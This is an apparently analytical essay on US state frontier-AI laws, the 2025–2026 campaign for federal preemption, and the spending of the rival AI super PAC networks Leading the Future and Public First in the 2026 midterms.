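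As of December 2026, only California's law is in force, so nobody yet knows how the three state laws will work together. Their narrow scope should help them survive challenges. Akerman argues that Illinois legislators relied on disclosure and private auditors to avoid constitutional and political trouble. New York limited its law to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, which may help defend it against a claim that it regulates business outside New York.

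Neither precaution would protect the laws from Congress. Illinois will accept a federal standard as a substitute only if that standard requires audits at least as strict as the state's, but Congress could override the Illinois law without meeting that condition.

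## The campaign for federal preemption and the 2026 midterm elections

Congress can override state AI laws, and by 2025 OpenAI and Google were both asking it to. Their side had a lot of money and a sympathetic president, but by December 2026 Congress had not passed a preemption law. These companies count as policy entrepreneurs by Mintrom's test because they want to change the law, not just defend it.

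### Big Tech as a "super policy entrepreneur"

Some scholars think the largest technology companies have outgrown the ordinary definition of a policy entrepreneur. *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2024) treats ChatGPT's launch as a focusing event that concentrated power in these companies. It adds a "technology stream" to Kingdon's three and argues that Big Tech uses this stream more to serve its own interests than to promote innovation.

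*The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2026) introduces the term "super policy entrepreneur" for an actor that is prominent in all of Kingdon's streams, exerts influence at every stage of policymaking, and works across many policy subsystems at once. Taeihagh told the National University of Singapore that large companies in other industries, such as oil and pharmaceuticals, mostly keep to their own field, while Microsoft and Alphabet operate in many sectors and countries. Governments also increasingly depend on these companies' products. Taeihagh had expected more clashes between the two sides but found something closer to "symbiosis".

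The concept of the super policy entrepreneur describes what companies are able to do, not what they achieve. Khanal and colleagues accept this: they call it an ideal type that real companies only approximate, and note that institutions and politics limit such companies' effects. The concept also fits the preemption campaign imperfectly, because the biggest known donors to the industry's election spending were a venture capital firm's founders and OpenAI's president, while Anthropic helped to fund the other side.

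*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews about how companies influence AI policy, held in January and February 2024 with experts from government, research and civil society. Agenda-setting came up as an important channel in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9. Interviewees said companies told policymakers that regulation would mean losing an "arms race" with China, steered attention towards particular uses of AI, and preferred to argue about technical details, where they knew more than anyone else. At the time, donations came up as important in only four interviews.

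Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about rules that were too weak than about rules designed to keep out small competitors. The study excluded people working for developers of general-purpose AI. It records which channels experts believed mattered, so it can't show how often any channel changed a policy. Companies have since invested more in advocacy. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O’Grady, 2026) reports that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists were working on AI by February 2026.

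### A patchwork and a race

The campaign for preemption has framed state AI laws as a patchwork and as a threat to American leadership in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that OpenAI, in its 2025 submission to the government, warned that a "patchwork" of state rules could undermine that leadership, and that Google asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, used both frames in March 2026 when he blamed "50 different state regulatory regimes" for endangering America's lead in the AI race.

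The choice of frame affects whether states or the federal government should decide. State legislatures routinely protect consumers, but interstate trade and rivalry with China are federal matters.

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws has some substance. Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade association, pointed to laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He argued that such conflicts hurt small businesses most. But the complaint is weaker for frontier models, because the laws of California, New York and Illinois largely match.

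The race with China is harder to assess because it is unclear how much requiring developers to publish a safety framework slows them down. The administration also did not treat the race as decisive when it set policy on chip exports. In December 2025, the month Trump signed an order against state AI laws, it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Such sales may keep China dependent on American technology, but advanced chips probably matter more to a race than a state's reporting deadlines.

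### The moratorium of 2025

In spring 2025 the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules into the Republicans' budget bill. A budget bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but its provisions must concern money. Senator Ted Cruz therefore proposed withholding federal broadband funding from any state that tried to regulate AI, as *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) describes.

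The opposition was unusually broad. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop the moratorium because it would take power away from their states. Child-safety groups feared losing state laws on chatbots and deepfakes, AI safety groups wanted states to stay free to regulate frontier models, and many conservatives distrusted the big technology companies. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a shorter moratorium with Cruz and then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

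That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once the deal had collapsed. The 47 Democrats and independents needed only four Republicans to join them. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) calls Blackburn "instrumental" in the defeat. The sequence of events supports that, though the governors' letter made it easier for a Republican to defy the president.

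The groups opposing the moratorium had an easier task than the supporters of California's SB 53 because they only had to agree on what they did not want. The moratorium's backers also lacked a federal policy to replace the state laws. Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, as saying the main objection was that "you can't preempt something with nothing". In Kingdon's terms, the politics stream was favourable but the policy stream had no acceptable proposal.

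Supporters tried again late in 2025 with the defence bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. That attempt also failed, and NOTUS attributes both failures to bipartisan opposition.

### From an order to a bill

After the second failure, Trump acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. Under the order, states with "onerous" laws could lose some broadband money. It also asked two White House officials to draft a federal law that would override state rules. The draft was to exempt state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the states' own use of AI. The child safety exemption addressed one of the objections that had helped defeat the moratorium.

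Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has repeatedly pointed out that an executive order cannot itself override a state law. By May 2026 several parts of the order had stalled, including the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws, according to The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state replaced the act before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have sped up the replacement, but the state had already postponed the law under pressure from its own businesses.

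The White House published its proposed framework for a federal law on 20 March 2026. It would bar states from regulating AI development or penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their products, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). States could still enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, and decide where data centres were built. The three state laws on frontier models would have been among the most exposed to preemption, since they regulate how companies develop AI.

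Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, saw the framework as an attempt to "build a larger tent". PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reported that House Republican leaders hoped to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills. Blackburn, who had her own AI bill, welcomed the discussion. Josh Gottheimer, a moderate Democrat, said the framework lacked strong accountability for AI companies.

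In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a much more substantial exchange. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a 269-page draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In return, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, hire licensed auditors every six months and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft used the same $500 million revenue threshold and definition of a catastrophe as the state laws.

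The draft is some evidence that scaling up worked. In 2025 supporters of preemption offered no federal safety rules, but a year later their most promising bill contained stricter versions of the rules in California and Illinois. State legislators did not write the bill, but they supplied its definitions, and their laws gave companies something to bargain over.

### Two networks of super PACs

The companies' investors also tried to change who sat in Congress. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that started in August 2025, wanted a single national framework to override state laws. Its founders copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies, which had spent more than $40 million in 2024 to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Fairshake supported friendly candidates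 of both parties and targeted a few hostile ones as a warning to others. Public First launched some months later to oppose Leading the Future and push for stronger safeguards. Both networks had one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

Totals for the two networks depend on what is counted. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit gives the largest figures. Federal filings give smaller ones for independent expenditures, which pay for advertising and similar work for or against a named candidate. The table's figures for one network come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Its figures for the other are sums of those in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

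| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | The founders of Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several staff |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Independent expenditures | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
| Share of these spent on Alex Bores's race | 22%, against him | 57%, for him |
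| Congressional candidates backed who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled at the time | 10 of 17 |

Public First's two totals differ partly because it passed money to other groups, including $3 million to a committee supporting the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53.

Advertisements from Leading the Future's network were seldom about AI. One for the Texas Republican Chris Gober called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). In the Illinois primaries, AI and cryptocurrency groups spent millions and often lost, and their advertisements only occasionally referred to their industries, according to Fortune (2026). Even a victory would therefore be weak evidence that voters support preemption.

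### Alex Bores's defeat

Bores, who helped write New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future opposed no other candidate, and spent more than $8 million on advertising that attacked him for having worked at the data analysis company Palantir. The group supported the weakened version of the RAISE Act that became law, so it objected mainly to the stronger bill he had wanted. Groups that favoured AI safety spent more than $19 million supporting him. On 23 June 2026 he lost to Micah Lasher by about 39% to 35%.

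Other candidates had reason to be afraid if Leading the Future caused that result, but Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* shows how hard this is to establish. Lasher was the protégé of the retiring congressman, had been Governor Hochul's policy director, and had endorsements from both. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave at least $10 million to back him. With Leading the Future's $8 million, that makes about $18 million, so the two sides' outside money was nearly equal.

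Bores's chances improved after the attacks began. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave him a 10% chance when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 and a 31% chance the day before the vote. He trailed by nine points in an April poll and by four or less in polls in May. The attacks brought him national publicity and attracted donors, which might account for the rise. But he was also campaigning throughout and could have gained support without the attacks. The effect of the spending in his favour is just as hard to judge, because much of it came near the end of the campaign.

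Voters also learned little about AI policy from the result. Lasher had campaigned for a national moratorium on building data centres and said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" interested in the race.

Leading the Future may have cared more about frightening other candidates than about this seat. Deterrence is hard to observe because a legislator who quietly drops a bill leaves no record of why. The visible reaction was a backlash. Public First's parent organisation said in June that it had raised $80 million, and its organisers attributed this to anger at the attacks, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said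 in October that he would not give again. Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Why win rates mislead

In November, 85% of Leading the Future's candidates won, compared with 59% of Public First's. But most of Leading the Future's general election money went to safe seats, where its candidates would probably have won anyway. Shortly before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

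Suppose favourites in safe seats win 98% of the time and candidates in close races win 50% of the time. Group A backs mostly safe-seat favourites, and Group B backs mostly candidates in close races.

| | Safe seats | Close races | Expected wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, spending has no effect | 40 | 8 | 43.2 of 48 | 90% |
| Group B, spending has no effect | 5 | 12 | 10.9 of 17 | 64% |
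| Group B, spending raises the chance in close races to 60% | 5 | 12 | 12.1 of 17 | 71% |

Group A has a far higher win rate than Group B even when neither affects any race, or when only Group B's spending works. A fairer measure would compare each group's wins with the number forecasters expected before it spent anything.

Primaries complicate this, because a seat that is safe in November can have a hard-fought primary, whose winner may hold the seat for decades. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, partly because it thought money did more there to make a candidate known. The strategy is sensible, but some of the network's early wins were not close either. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* notes that Gober and another Texas candidate avoided a run-off by winning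 more than half the vote. The network had spent over $1.2 million on the two.

Public First's best example of a race its spending may have decided is probably the primary of Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman from North Carolina. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that she led by little more than 1,000 votes after the network spent $1.6 million to support her. If the spending won over about 500 people who would otherwise have voted for her main opponent, it decided the race, at roughly $3,200 a vote. That seems plausible, but the result alone can't prove it.

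The industry did badly in competitive general elections. Leading the Future's network spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White 2026) found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency money had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. The combined sums are weaker evidence about AI, because most of the losing side's money was cryptocurrency money spent against Sherrod Brown, who won and returned to the Senate.

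### The Democratic wave and the data centres

Republicans, who received half of Leading the Future's independent spending, had a terrible year, so the defeats of its candidates in close races do not show that its advertising failed. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. The Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC with no particular interest in AI, spent more than $558 million and lost its five most expensive races.

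The wave also reached seats that had looked safe. Leading the Future backed Aaron Flint in a Montana district that Fox News described in April as "reliably Republican", and he lost in November. Public First's results are weak evidence for the same reason. About two-thirds of its independent spending supported Democrats, who did well overall, while several of the Republicans it backed lost.

AI had some effect of its own on the election, mostly through data centres. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. These votes are better evidence of that effect than the congressional results because ballot measures carry no party labels. Power prices had been rising, and Democrats such as Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, campaigned on unease about data centres, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

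In exit polling, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The figure does not measure how many votes the issue changed, since committed Democrats could name it and still vote as they always had. It also combines AI with data centres, and a voter who resents a data centre and a higher electricity bill may have no opinion on safety frameworks.

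Both networks claimed success. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, called the result "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation. He could point to the election of Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had helped write Colorado's AI Act. Leading the Future could cite its 41 winners and Bores's defeat.

Helping a candidate win also doesn't guarantee support for preemption in Congress. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails". Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, thinks members of Congress will now fear voters more than AI money. The exit polls make that a reasonable guess, though he works for a progressive group that favours that outcome.

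### Anthropic's interest

Critics of Public First say that it promotes rules that would help Anthropic's business. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's parent organisation, Public First Action, and said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while well-funded groups opposed regulation, WYSU (2026) reports. Anthropic barred the use of this money to influence federal elections. That restriction may matter less than it seems, because the gift can pay for other work and free other donations for campaigning. Amodei and five Anthropic employees also gave the network about $3.2 million of their own money, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

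Anthropic gave a quarter of the $80 million that Public First Action says it raised. Non-profits of this type need not name their donors, so it is hard to say whose interests the rest of the money represents. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised this secrecy. Leading the Future also has an affiliate of this kind, Build American AI.

Molly White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the fight mirrored the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. As with the state laws, Anthropic has a commercial interest in binding its competitors, and OpenAI in avoiding new costs. A funder's motive does not settle whether a rule is good, but it is a reason to look carefully at which rules each network leaves out.

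### Preemption in December 2026

Democrats will control the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44 when the new Congress meets in January. Obernolte and Trahan's bill, now called the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed to rewrite it so that federal law would override only weaker state laws. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

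A federal minimum of this kind would let states add stricter rules, which is close to the opposite of what the industry asked for in 2025. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, would leave risks that cross state lines to the federal government but keep state powers over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. He also objected to a three-year freeze on state rules, calling three years "a lifetime in AI".

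Trahan's version faces obstacles too. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The Democrats would have to find four Republicans and then get Trump's signature. The network's allies in Congress can therefore probably block or at least weaken a strict federal law. But a preemption law faces the same obstacles, and the state laws remain in force as long as Congress passes nothing.
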